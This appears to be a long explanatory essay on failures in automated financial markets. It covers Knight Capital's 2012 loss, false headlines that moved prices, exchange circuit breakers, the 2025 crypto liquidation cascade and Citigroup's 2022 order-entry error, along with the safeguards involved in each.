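Positions probably grew more slowly at first, but even at a hundredth of the average rate they would have passed $2 million in less than a minute and a half. If Knight had lost the same 7 percent on a $2 million position, the error would have cost it about $140,000.

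A hard stop at $2 million might have caused trouble on other days, because the account also held positions from ordinary business. Comparing orders in with orders out seems the best choice. It could have blocked the surplus orders and left the rest of Knight's business running, without anyone having to guess the right dollar limit in advance. The check would have had to run outside the router's own code, because Power Peg's counter had done much the same job until Knight accidentally disabled it.

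Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. But when Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had also been warned by a smaller accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated prices from it when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not look more broadly at how its other systems might send mistaken orders.

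Allspaw warns against this kind of reasoning. After an accident, it is easy to identify the step that would have prevented it, but that does not explain why the people involved thought their work was safe. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, and the SEC does not explain why. This is a fair criticism of blaming the technician, or of assuming that a second one would have caught the mistake. It applies less to an independent limit on the orders leaving the firm, because such a limit works whatever the cause of the error. A reader replying to Allspaw similarly argued that good software practices are not enough without separate controls to limit the damage.

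### The cost to Knight

The day after the incident, Knight put its pre-tax loss at about $440 million, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). The final figure was $461.1 million, which is why both numbers are in circulation. The final loss was about two and a half times Knight's pre-tax profit for 2011, which Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* gives as $187.1 million.

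On 6 August a group of investors, including the automated trading firm Getco, put $400 million into Knight in return for preferred stock that would convert into most of the company. Knight and Getco announced a merger that December and completed it on 1 July 2013 (KCG Holdings, *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger*, 2013). Mondo Visione (2013) reports that most Knight shares were exchanged for $3.75 each in cash, a little over a third of their $10.33 price the day before the error.

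In October 2013 Knight, by then part of the merged company, agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had lost on the trades, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

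## False headlines: the hacked Associated Press tweet of 2013 and the tariff report of 2025

US share prices swung sharply on false news in April 2013 and again in April 2025. Unlike Knight's software, which misread a correct input, any program that traded on this news may have been working exactly as its owner intended.

### How a program reads the news

Trading programs that read news usually depend on a supplier that turns articles into numbers. The method can be crude. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tag words, score each as good or bad, and add up the scores. According to the Press Herald, Thomson Reuters also identified who had done what, where and when, and sent this information as code in less than a thousandth of a second. Its customers decided how much weight to give each word and news outlet.

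RavenPack, another supplier, scores every article on the Dow Jones Newswire within about 0.3 seconds. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) explains that its software identifies which companies an article mentions and, where it can, the topic. The software then scores the article's tone from 0 (bad for the company) to 100 (good), and its relevance to each company, also from 0 to 100. In a takeover story, the buyer scores 100 for relevance and a bank advising on the deal scores about 20. RavenPack recommends using only articles that score 90 or more for relevance. The customer's program then applies its own trading rule to the scores.

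None of these scores measures whether the article is true. A program's main protection against false news is the weight its owner gives to each source, so it treats a false sentence from a trusted outlet as valid data. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on trading programs, told the Press Herald in 2013 that most news-reading programs simply counted positive and negative words. Researchers have since tried language models, which can do much more than count words, on these hoaxes and on fabricated news.

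### 23 April 2013: a tweet from a hacked account

At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) reports that a fund in Toronto that tracks the S&P 500 fell 0.95 percent in just over two minutes. The S&P 500 itself briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* (Miedema).

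At 1:10:02 an AP writer, Sam Hananel, tweeted that hackers had sent the message. Four seconds later a White House correspondent in the building's basement added that the account seemed hacked. Prices stopped falling at about the time these two people with first-hand knowledge spoke up, and recovered as fast as they had fallen. Baldauf and Mollner think a larger fall would probably have triggered trading halts or the programs' own safety limits.

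The market had reacted much as it might have to a real attack. Gold and US government bonds rose, and oil fell. In Toronto, 489 securities fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not move. Mining shares tended to rise and bank shares to fall.

A careful reader had some reason to doubt the tweet. No other outlet had the story, and the head of one analytics firm pointed out to Carrier Management (2013) that AP's style is "President Obama" or "Obama", never "Barack Obama". But earlier hoaxes had come from newly created accounts, while this one came from an account traders had good reason to trust. Dataminr, a firm that scans Twitter for investors, warned its clients of a probable hack at 1:11, when prices were already recovering.

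### Who sold first in 2013

The timing of the tweet and the size of the fall are well established, but how much of the selling came from programs, and whether those programs were reacting to the tweet itself or just to the falling price, has to be inferred.

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most programs respond to data within thousandths of a second, so Hunsader concluded that people had sold first and that programs had joined in once prices were falling. A person could read the tweet and sell within 15 seconds, but a program could also have taken that long if it received the tweet late or if its owner had set it to wait until other accounts repeated the news.

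Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, thought programs may have sold in direct response to the tweet. Ron Brown of Thomson Reuters told the Press Herald that even the slowest computer could not have missed "explosions", "Obama" and "White House" together, although the company's own feed for trading programs did not include Twitter.

Baldauf and Mollner have firmer evidence, but only on what happened to traders whose offers were already in the order book. They ranked brokers on the Toronto exchange by how quickly their clients had posted offers at new prices that morning. In the first moments after the tweet, trades against the faster brokers' waiting offers fell by about 12 lots a second relative to the slower brokers' (a lot is usually 100 shares), because the faster clients had cancelled their offers before anyone could take advantage of the old prices. Over the next two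 minutes or so, as those clients posted offers at the new prices, trades against the faster brokers' offers rose by about 46 lots a second relative to the slower brokers'.

So fast traders did react, and they left slower ones holding the outdated offers. This doesn't show who started the selling, because withdrawing an offer to buy is not selling, and a program might have withdrawn because prices were falling elsewhere. Carrier Management reported that the withdrawals and stop-loss orders made the fall worse. Both also occurred in the crash of May 2010.

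### 7 April 2025: a headline that people passed on

Share prices had been falling since 2 April, when President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most trading partners. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide". By 10:11 his reply had become a headline that Trump was considering a pause for all countries except China. The times below come mainly from Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*.

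| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with nearly 700 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous X account with 850,000 followers, posts it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on CNBC, a business television channel, repeat the claim, and a banner on screen soon shows it |
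| Soon after | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

The market swung by about $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629 (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*). The S&P 500 ended the day 0.2 percent lower (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*).

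Prices began to rise about two minutes before the first known post, so the posts on X can't have started the rally, though they probably added to it. Czopek could not find where the headline began. Hammer Capital said trading desks had started sending it out at 10:09, and that the account was "regurgitating what the market was reacting to". The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had seen the headline in another post and decided it must be credible because of how the market was moving. CNBC said it had aired the claim while following the market's moves in real time.

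People took the rising price as evidence for the headline that was pushing it up. Trading programs can form the same kind of loop, but this one depended on people. A presenter, news editors and the owner of a large account each passed on the claim when they could have checked it first.

It is unclear how much of the buying came from programs. A program set to treat Reuters as reliable would have accepted the headline as valid, but we don't know whether any bought for that reason.

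The claim was also believable, so a check for implausible news would probably have let it through. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for all countries except China, which was close to what the false headline had described.

### Emulex: a hoax from before fast news-reading programs

On 25 August 2000, several news organisations republished a press release that Mark Jakob had faked to look as if it came from Emulex, a Californian technology company. It falsely said that the chief executive had resigned, that the company was lowering its reported earnings and that the SEC was investigating. In 16 minutes the shares fell 59 percent, from $103.94 to $43, which cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading. Trading resumed after the hoax came to light, and the shares closed at $105.75, according to the SEC's *Christopher Wolf*. Investors who had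 sold during the fall did not benefit from the recovery, and the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million.

False news can evidently cause a crash without fast news-reading programs. The comparison with 2013 is rough, because the Emulex release undermined the value of a single company, while the AP tweet frightened the whole market but gave no direct reason to doubt any company's accounts. The biggest change was probably speed, since the Emulex fall lasted long enough for an exchange to step in and the whole fall in 2013 took about two minutes.

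A false input can be as small as a wrong date on an otherwise correct article. In September 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy filing appeared on Google's news service as if it were new. *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) reports that the airline's shares fell from nearly $12 to $3 in about 15 minutes.

### When the software scores a true article wrongly

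In all of these cases, people and programs could see the same words, so it is hard to separate the effect of machine reading from the effect of the news. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa used RavenPack's mistakes to separate the two.

RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009 and later improved how it judged relevance. It also rescored articles back to 2004 with each new version of the software. The researchers treated the newest score as correct and the older score as the one customers had traded on. Where the two differed, programs had received a wrong score for a genuine article, while anyone who read the article itself was unaffected.

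Some articles had little to do with a company, but the old software had marked them as highly relevant. In the first few seconds, prices moved about as much as they did after relevant news. After about 30 seconds, long enough for a fast reader to read the article, prices began to move back, and most of the change had reversed within two minutes.

The researchers compared these articles with similar ones from before the launch, when nobody could have traded on the scores. The extra price move in the first five seconds was only about half a basis point (0.005%), or a quarter of a cent on a $50 share. The estimated reversal was about as large but not statistically significant, so the evidence that prices bounced back is weaker than the evidence that they moved.

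The old software also made the opposite mistake, marking 7,342 relevant articles as irrelevant after the launch. Von Beschwitz and colleagues compared these with 314,570 articles that it had scored correctly. On average, the first five seconds after an article accounted for 13.2 percent of the price movement over the first two minutes. A correct score raised this share by 1.3 percentage points, sped up trading and reduced liquidity. Before the launch there was no significant difference between the two groups, which is good evidence that the scores caused the later differences.

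The final version of the study (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020), published in the *Review of Asset Pricing Studies*, describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected. This is reassuring about everyday mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about a day like 23 April 2013. The study averages over routine company news and covers a single supplier, and a wrong relevance score for one company gives nobody a reason to sell the whole market. The claim that people made the corrections is also inferred from their timing, and slower programs could have made them too.

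The researchers also found that traders reacted more strongly to the scores in industries where the scores had predicted prices well over the previous six months. That is sensible, but it means that a mistake does more damage when its source has a good record.

### Waiting for a second source

After the AP hoax, *The Economist* suggested that trading programs should look for several sources before acting. But most headlines from a good source are true, and waiting costs money on each one.

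Suppose a firm makes $10,000 by trading at once on a true headline, but only $2,000 by waiting for confirmation, because most of the price move is over by then. If it trades at once on a false headline, it loses $10,000. If *p* is the chance that the headline is true, trading at once earns 10,000*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting earns 2,000*p*. Trading at once pays better whenever *p* is above 56 percent. With a source that is right 99 times in 100, trading at once earns an average of $9,800 per headline, and waiting earns $1,980. A firm that understands the risk will therefore still trade at once, and will eventually trade on a hoax.

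Dugast and Foucault modeled many traders facing this choice. In their model, as fast trading gets cheaper, more traders act before checking, and prices jump and reverse more often. But prices also reflect true news sooner, and they are no less accurate once everyone has had time to check. The AP tweet fits the model's prediction that a false report is more likely to move the price when it comes from a reliable source, because more traders act on it unchecked.

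For some news, even a short wait is expensive. *Do high frequency traders need to be regulated* reports about 500 changes to the best prices for one fund in the first quarter of a second after economic announcements. But official statistics come out at known times from known publishers, so firms have less need to confirm them. A rule that applied only to unscheduled news would avoid much of the cost.

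Such a rule would have worked in 2013, when no other outlet confirmed the explosions and the denial came in just over two minutes. It would probably have failed in 2025. By the time Reuters ran the story, a program would have counted three sources, Walter Bloomberg, CNBC and Reuters, although Reuters had taken the story from CNBC and none of the three had it from the White House. The rule would also have failed for Emulex, because several news organisations had republished the same fake release.

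Checking the original interview would have been better than counting how many times the headline had been repeated. Hassett's interview had been public for more than an hour and a half, and anyone who replayed it would have seen that he had not said what the headline claimed. Asking the White House was slower, since its denial came 22 minutes after the first post on X, a very long delay for a trader.

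A firm can also pause its trading programs when alarming news appears. In 2007 The Trade's *News analytics* reported that investment banks were using machine-readable news to warn them when they might need to suspend an algorithm or change its settings. Pausing keeps a program from selling on a hoax and gives someone time to read the story. But if many firms pause at the same headline, buyers can disappear, as they did in May 2010.

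## Automatic safeguards that halt or force trades: August 2015, January 2016 and October 2025

An exchange that pauses trading for everyone at once can avoid what happened in May 2010, when buyers withdrew but sellers did not. But the software that imposes the pause also reacts to prices, which can be out of date or distorted. The same is true of the programs that crypto exchanges use to sell the holdings of customers whose collateral runs short. Automatic pauses disrupted share trading in the US in August 2015 and in China in January 2016, and automatic sales deepened a crypto crash in October 2025.

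### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the successor to the single-share pauses of 2010, took effect in 2013. Software averages a share's trade prices over the last five minutes and sets a band around the average. Nobody may trade the share outside that band. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with an average price of $25. Its band is 5 percent either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw the offers at that price. If any are left, trading in the share stops on all US markets for at least five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price.

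Because the band follows the price, LULD pauses trading after sudden moves but not slow ones. A share that fell steadily by 1 percent a minute would lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour, but it would not normally trigger a pause, since the average trails the price by only about two and a half minutes.

Prices usually swing most just after the market opens, so in 2015 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes, at 10 percent for most large companies' shares.

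### 24 August 2015: 1,278 pauses in one day

LULD had mostly dealt with trouble in single shares until Monday 24 August 2015. Share prices had fallen around the world overnight, and E-mini futures dropped to their 5 percent limit before US shares began trading at 9:30 a.m. SEC staff described the morning in a research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 percent down and was 7.8 percent down by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

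Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these pauses, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, according to Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a paper for the New York Stock Exchange. Most such products are exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and have shares that trade on an exchange. SEC staff also counted 1,278 pauses in total, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Gerig and Murphy (2016) report in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 funds.

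Some funds fell much further than their holdings. *Mini Flash Crash Bites Some ETFs* lists a dividend fund that traded down 36 percent and a cautious mixed fund that traded down roughly 50 percent. A fund holding equal amounts of each S&P 500 company fell 42 percent, although the same companies weighted by size, as SPY holds them, never fell more than about 8 percent. Anyone whose stop-loss order sold one of these funds near the bottom took a large loss, even though the fund's holdings had fallen much less.

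### Why pauses in the parts disturbed the price of the whole

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. But a trader who wants to buy an underpriced fund and sell the shares it holds must know what those shares are worth and be able to sell them.

On 24 August many of the holdings had no current price. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. LULD then paused others. Suppose a fund holds equal dollar amounts of ten stocks, and three of them are not trading. If each of the three could be down anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, the fund's value is uncertain by 6 percent. Traders who buy the fund also cannot sell those three stocks to offset the risk, so they have reason to wait or offer a very low price.

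A BlackRock paper reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha reports that many market makers stopped arbitraging funds of US shares for this reason. After each pause, staff had to restart their pricing systems by hand, and many firms had too few people to handle so many pauses. BlackRock manages many of the funds concerned, so it had an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules rather than the funds.

Other safeguards removed buyers too. According to Wilson and colleagues, market makers' programs probably treated the huge gaps between the prices of funds and the value of their holdings as data errors and shut down. Some firms reached the risk limits required by the market access rule, which the SEC had enforced against Knight, and could not offer to buy more until someone overrode the limit. As in 2010, firms also feared that exchanges would cancel their trades, though the exchanges cancelled very few.

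Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although every share it held had opened on time. This example helps the New York Stock Exchange, which was defending its slow openings, but *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that SEC staff made a case study of the same fund.

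The differences in how three S&P 500 funds traded are even harder to explain. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), an exploratory study by a consulting firm, found that SPY and Vanguard's VOO stayed fairly close to E-mini prices. BlackRock's IVV diverged from them, and trading in it paused twice. Between the pauses, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell IVV was more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two funds. All three hold essentially the same shares, so traders had the same information about what each was worth. IVV must have had a problem specific to it, which its first pause may have made worse.

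Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest, and funds whose order books had thinned the most were five times more likely to pause than those whose books had thinned the least. In their sample, 180 of the 231 funds that paused did so for the first time before 9:45. The earliest pauses therefore seem to have been a response to heavy selling and too few buyers, the conditions LULD is meant to address.

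The later pauses are harder to defend. Over 60 percent of the day's pauses came when prices were rising. At 9:45 the bands narrowed to their normal width, so a fund that had fallen quickly within a wide band had to recover within a narrow one. A market maker described the result to Wilson and colleagues as "elevator down" and "stairs up". For example, a fund could drop from $50 to $45 without leaving its 10 percent band. If it then rebounded quickly after 9:45, it would hit the 5 percent band at $47.25, pause for five minutes, and hit the next one at about $49.61.

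### The halt that did not happen

US markets also have a market-wide halt, which stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent. On 24 August the index showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, so the halt did not trigger. The index uses each share's latest price on the exchange where it is listed, so it still used Friday's closing price for every share that the New York Stock Exchange had not yet opened. At the prices people were paying elsewhere, the same shares had lost about 8 percent.

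The largest safeguard in the market therefore relied on an input that was three days old. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped. It would have given exchanges time to open the remaining shares, but SPY recovered within minutes without one, and a halt at 9:35 would have stopped trading near the day's lowest prices until 9:50.

The slow openings also show a drawback of human judgement. The exchange's designated market makers, who are responsible for opening each share, took extra time to find reasonable prices and put in 6.4 times their normal amount of money. That probably steadied the shares they were handling. Meanwhile, programs elsewhere were pricing funds without the information those openings would have provided.

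Regulators and exchanges later changed several of the rules. If a share has no opening trade, its first band now depends on the previous day's closing price instead of the midpoint between offers to buy and sell. That midpoint can be far from any sensible price when few people are trading. The SEC approved this change to prevent unnecessary pauses, and according to an analysis cited by Wilson and colleagues, it could prevent 80 to 90 percent of them. The exchanges have also dropped the double-width bands at the opening, and the New York Stock Exchange has stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

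### January 2016: two market closures in four days

China introduced market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016. They were triggered by moves in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent ended it for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system from 8 January.

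Once trading resumed after the first halt, the index had to fall only about two more percentage points to reach the second threshold, after which no one could sell until the next day. That gave investors a reason to sell at once, even if they had no new information about the companies they owned.

Suppose a fund needs to raise cash today. Selling immediately would cost it 1 percent in price impact, and being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost it 5 percent on average. It should sell immediately if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 20 percent. Its sale then pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt for the next fund making the same calculation.

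Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the "magnet effect". In their mathematical model, trading stops when the price falls to a set level. As the price nears that level, it swings more violently, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading volume jumps. The price therefore reaches that level more often than it would without the halt. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a halt tends to lower the share price, perhaps because buyers pay less for something they may be unable to sell.

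One reason is that some investors have borrowed to buy their shares. They can normally limit their losses by selling as the price falls, but they cannot sell during a halt, and the price could be much lower when trading resumes. The cautious choice is therefore to sell before a halt, when the remaining buyers may be people who already thought the shares were worth less.

### How strong is the evidence for a rush?

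Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Chinese halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. But two days of trading are a small sample, and frightened investors might have sold just as quickly without the thresholds. Individual investors also do much more of the trading in China than in most large markets, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

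There are some signs of the effect in the US too. Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that they had held back on 24 August partly because they expected a market-wide halt and did not want to be stuck with whatever they had bought. This would have reduced the number of buyers, which affects prices in much the same way as a rush of sellers.

Other evidence suggests that prices near a threshold often recover. In 2025, US shares reached the edge of their LULD bands 97,195 times, and only 10,763 (11.1 percent) of these cases ended in a pause. In the rest, traders accepted or withdrew the offers at that price within 15 seconds. If traders generally rushed to get out before a pause, arguably more cases should have ended in one. However, a five-minute pause in one share matters little to most people, so these figures are weaker evidence about a halt that closes the whole market for a day.

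A halt can also stop a rush that is already under way. The E-mini's recovery after its five-second pause in 2010 is consistent with this. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market crashes to bank runs, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to sell first. Halts are regulators' standard tool against such runs, though the researchers think halts remain poorly understood. Chen and colleagues find that halts can make investors better or worse off overall.

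The design of the halt rules probably matters a lot. The Chinese rules combined a low first threshold, a second threshold only slightly further on, and a long closure, each of which makes it more urgent to sell early.

### 10 October 2025: safeguards that sell

Much crypto trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. A customer puts up collateral, called margin, and can take a position many times larger. With $1,000 of margin, a customer might hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 10 percent drop in bitcoin's price would wipe out the margin, and the exchange or its other customers would have to cover any further loss.

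To prevent this, the exchange's software closes the position when the margin gets too low. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on this forced liquidation to stay solvent. It works much like a stop-loss order, except that the exchange sets the level and the customer cannot cancel it. Forced sales can therefore trigger one another, as the ten stop-loss orders did.

If there are no buyers for forced sales at a good enough price, many exchanges close the positions of customers on the winning side of the trade, which is known as auto-deleveraging. A customer can therefore lose a profitable position because of somebody else's debts.

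On 10 October 2025, President Trump said he would impose an additional 100 percent tariff on China. Over the next 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, the largest amount on record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That figure is the size of the positions, and customers lost less than that. CoinGecko, a crypto data company, reports that $6.93 billion was liquidated in 40 minutes and $3.21 billion in the minute at 21:15 UTC.

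The minute-by-minute figures are uncertain because Binance, the largest crypto exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven such crashes, therefore had to infer forced selling from other trading data. It also found that early-warning signs differed from one crash to another, so people monitoring the market may struggle to spot the next one.

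Better data is available for Hyperliquid, an exchange whose transactions are public. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that it closed about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging that day, with many accounts affected within five minutes. People could not have reviewed these closures one at a time. Collecting debts afterwards would also have been hard. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that where customers hold their own assets, an exchange may have no practical way to collect from them later.

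### A price from the exchange's own order book

The disputed part of the episode concerns USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar, which some Binance customers had used as collateral for their trades. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reports that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance during the crash. It stayed at about 99 cents on two other trading venues, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* notes that the company behind USDe was still letting holders redeem it, so the low price on Binance was a poor measure of the token's worth.

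The Defiant reports that Binance's software valued this collateral at the price in its own order book, where few buyers were left. A customer with 10,000 USDe had $9,900 of collateral at the outside price but only $6,500 at Binance's. If the customer's other trades had lost $6,000, the lower valuation could have triggered a forced sale, even though the outside price left a comfortable margin. Selling the USDe on Binance would then have lowered the price the software used to value other customers' USDe.

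Haseeb Qureshi, a crypto investor quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, said Binance had liquidated positions it should not have, and that "good liquidation mechanisms don't trigger on flash crashes". Qureshi added that Binance's systems were so unstable that market makers could not move their holdings between exchanges. This would explain why nobody bought USDe for 65 cents on Binance and sold it for 99 cents elsewhere. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed Binance's promotion of USDe for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe.

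Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* places the faulty prices for USDe and two other tokens between 21:36 and 22:15 UTC, at least 20 minutes after the worst minute of liquidations. If that is right, those prices could have harmed customers who held the tokens on Binance but could not have started the wider crash. Datawallet, a trade website, is not a strong source, but its timeline is consistent with the size of the sell-off on exchanges that did not use Binance's prices.

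The same timeline also shows that, from 21:18, Binance was slow to move customers' assets between their own accounts while liquidations continued. For more than half an hour, some customers who were watching their positions and had money to protect them may have been unable to transfer it in time.

Binance acknowledged that "technical issues" had contributed to losses and paid affected customers about $283 million. Two days later it promised another $300 million to customers who had suffered forced liquidations, and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

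### Stopping compared with selling

A false price can trigger either a trading halt or a forced sale, but only the forced sale takes away the customer's holding. If trading in USDe had stopped at 65 cents and resumed at 99, holders would still have had the token. Customers whose USDe the exchange had sold at 65 cents did not benefit from the recovery.

Waiting is also risky, because the low price may turn out to be right. The table continues the example of the customer with 10,000 USDe and a $6,000 loss on other trades, which the exchange has already closed.

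| What the exchange does at $0.65 | If USDe returns to $0.99 | If USDe falls to $0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the collateral | The customer keeps $500 | The customer keeps $500 |
| Waits | The customer keeps $3,900 | The customer keeps nothing, and the exchange is short by $3,000 |

Selling cost the customer $3,400 if the fall was false, and saved the exchange $3,000 if it was real. The exchange writes the rule, and it bears none of the customer's loss unless it chooses to pay compensation. A crypto exchange would also find it hard to copy LULD's trading pauses, which apply to every US market that trades the share. If one crypto exchange stops trading, prices keep moving on the others and its customers' debts can keep growing.

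The exchange could still act more cautiously, as LULD does, without stopping the market. An average price from several exchanges would have valued USDe at well above 65 cents, and a short wait might have filtered out a brief drop. Both measures would also slow the response to a real collapse.

People have to make these choices before a crash, because $3 billion of liquidations in a minute leaves no time to make them during one. Binance's staff had apparently already noticed the weakness. On 6 October the exchange announced that it would value certain kinds of collateral using outside prices instead of its own order book, according to Yellow, a crypto news site. The change was due on 14 October, four days after the crash.

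## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: a typing error that a person was meant to catch

The trading halts and forced sales of 2015, 2016 and 2025 took effect without anyone approving them. At Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2022, the software stopped twice for a trader to confirm an order that was thousands of times too large, and the trader confirmed it both times. Share prices fell across Europe within minutes.

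Two British regulators investigated and fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the order, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier problems. The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. All times below are London time.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

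That morning a client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a global share index. Buying them would expose Citigroup to a fall in the index, so a trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares.

A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable. At 8:54 the trader entered the order directly into Citigroup's order-entry system, PTE, which had one field for a basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so this created orders to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

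The trader did check the size, but looked at only one field on the screen. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected. The minus sign presumably did not stand out on an order to sell. Other fields showed the true value, and the trader would probably have looked at one of them if the software had left this field blank.

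### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block is a preset limit that stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block is a kind of prior approval that applies only to unusual orders, holding each one until the trader confirms or cancels it. Firms use both because hard limits tight enough to catch every mistake would also stop legitimate trades.

Citigroup's London desk had soft blocks on baskets worth more than $100 million, and on orders for a single share above $50 million or above 30 percent of that share's normal daily volume. Its hard blocks applied only to single orders, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders, worth $248 billion, out of 349. The other 291, worth $196 billion, could go ahead if the trader confirmed them.

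Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. In 2022 the limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order. London also had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a share's average daily volume, but it did not cover orders sent to execution algorithms. According to the FCA, it would have stopped every order in the basket if it had.

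A $4 billion limit is very loose for a $58 million trade, but it would still have stopped this order because typing dollars into the units field made the order nearly 7,700 times too large. With that mistake, any intended trade above about $520,000 would have hit the limit. If the trader had instead typed an extra zero, the order would have been for $580 million, and only a soft block could have caught it. To catch smaller errors like this, a firm has to either rely on a person's attention or set hard limits that will sometimes block ordinary trades.

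### 711 warnings in one window

At 8:56, PTE opened a pop-up listing 711 warnings, 65 about hard blocks and 646 about soft blocks. It showed only 18 lines at once, so the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling, and chose to override.

The warning about the basket's total value, or "wave notional", was at the bottom of the list and did not give a figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Missing data had therefore weakened two checks on the same order.

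Traders also had reason to think the pop-up was unimportant. In November 2020 someone on the same desk closed it while selling a $12.5 million basket, and afterwards said traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. The warning was correct that time, because a software update had put price limits on the orders by mistake. Citigroup made a small loss. Three months earlier, its internal auditors had reported that nobody in the European business monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks.

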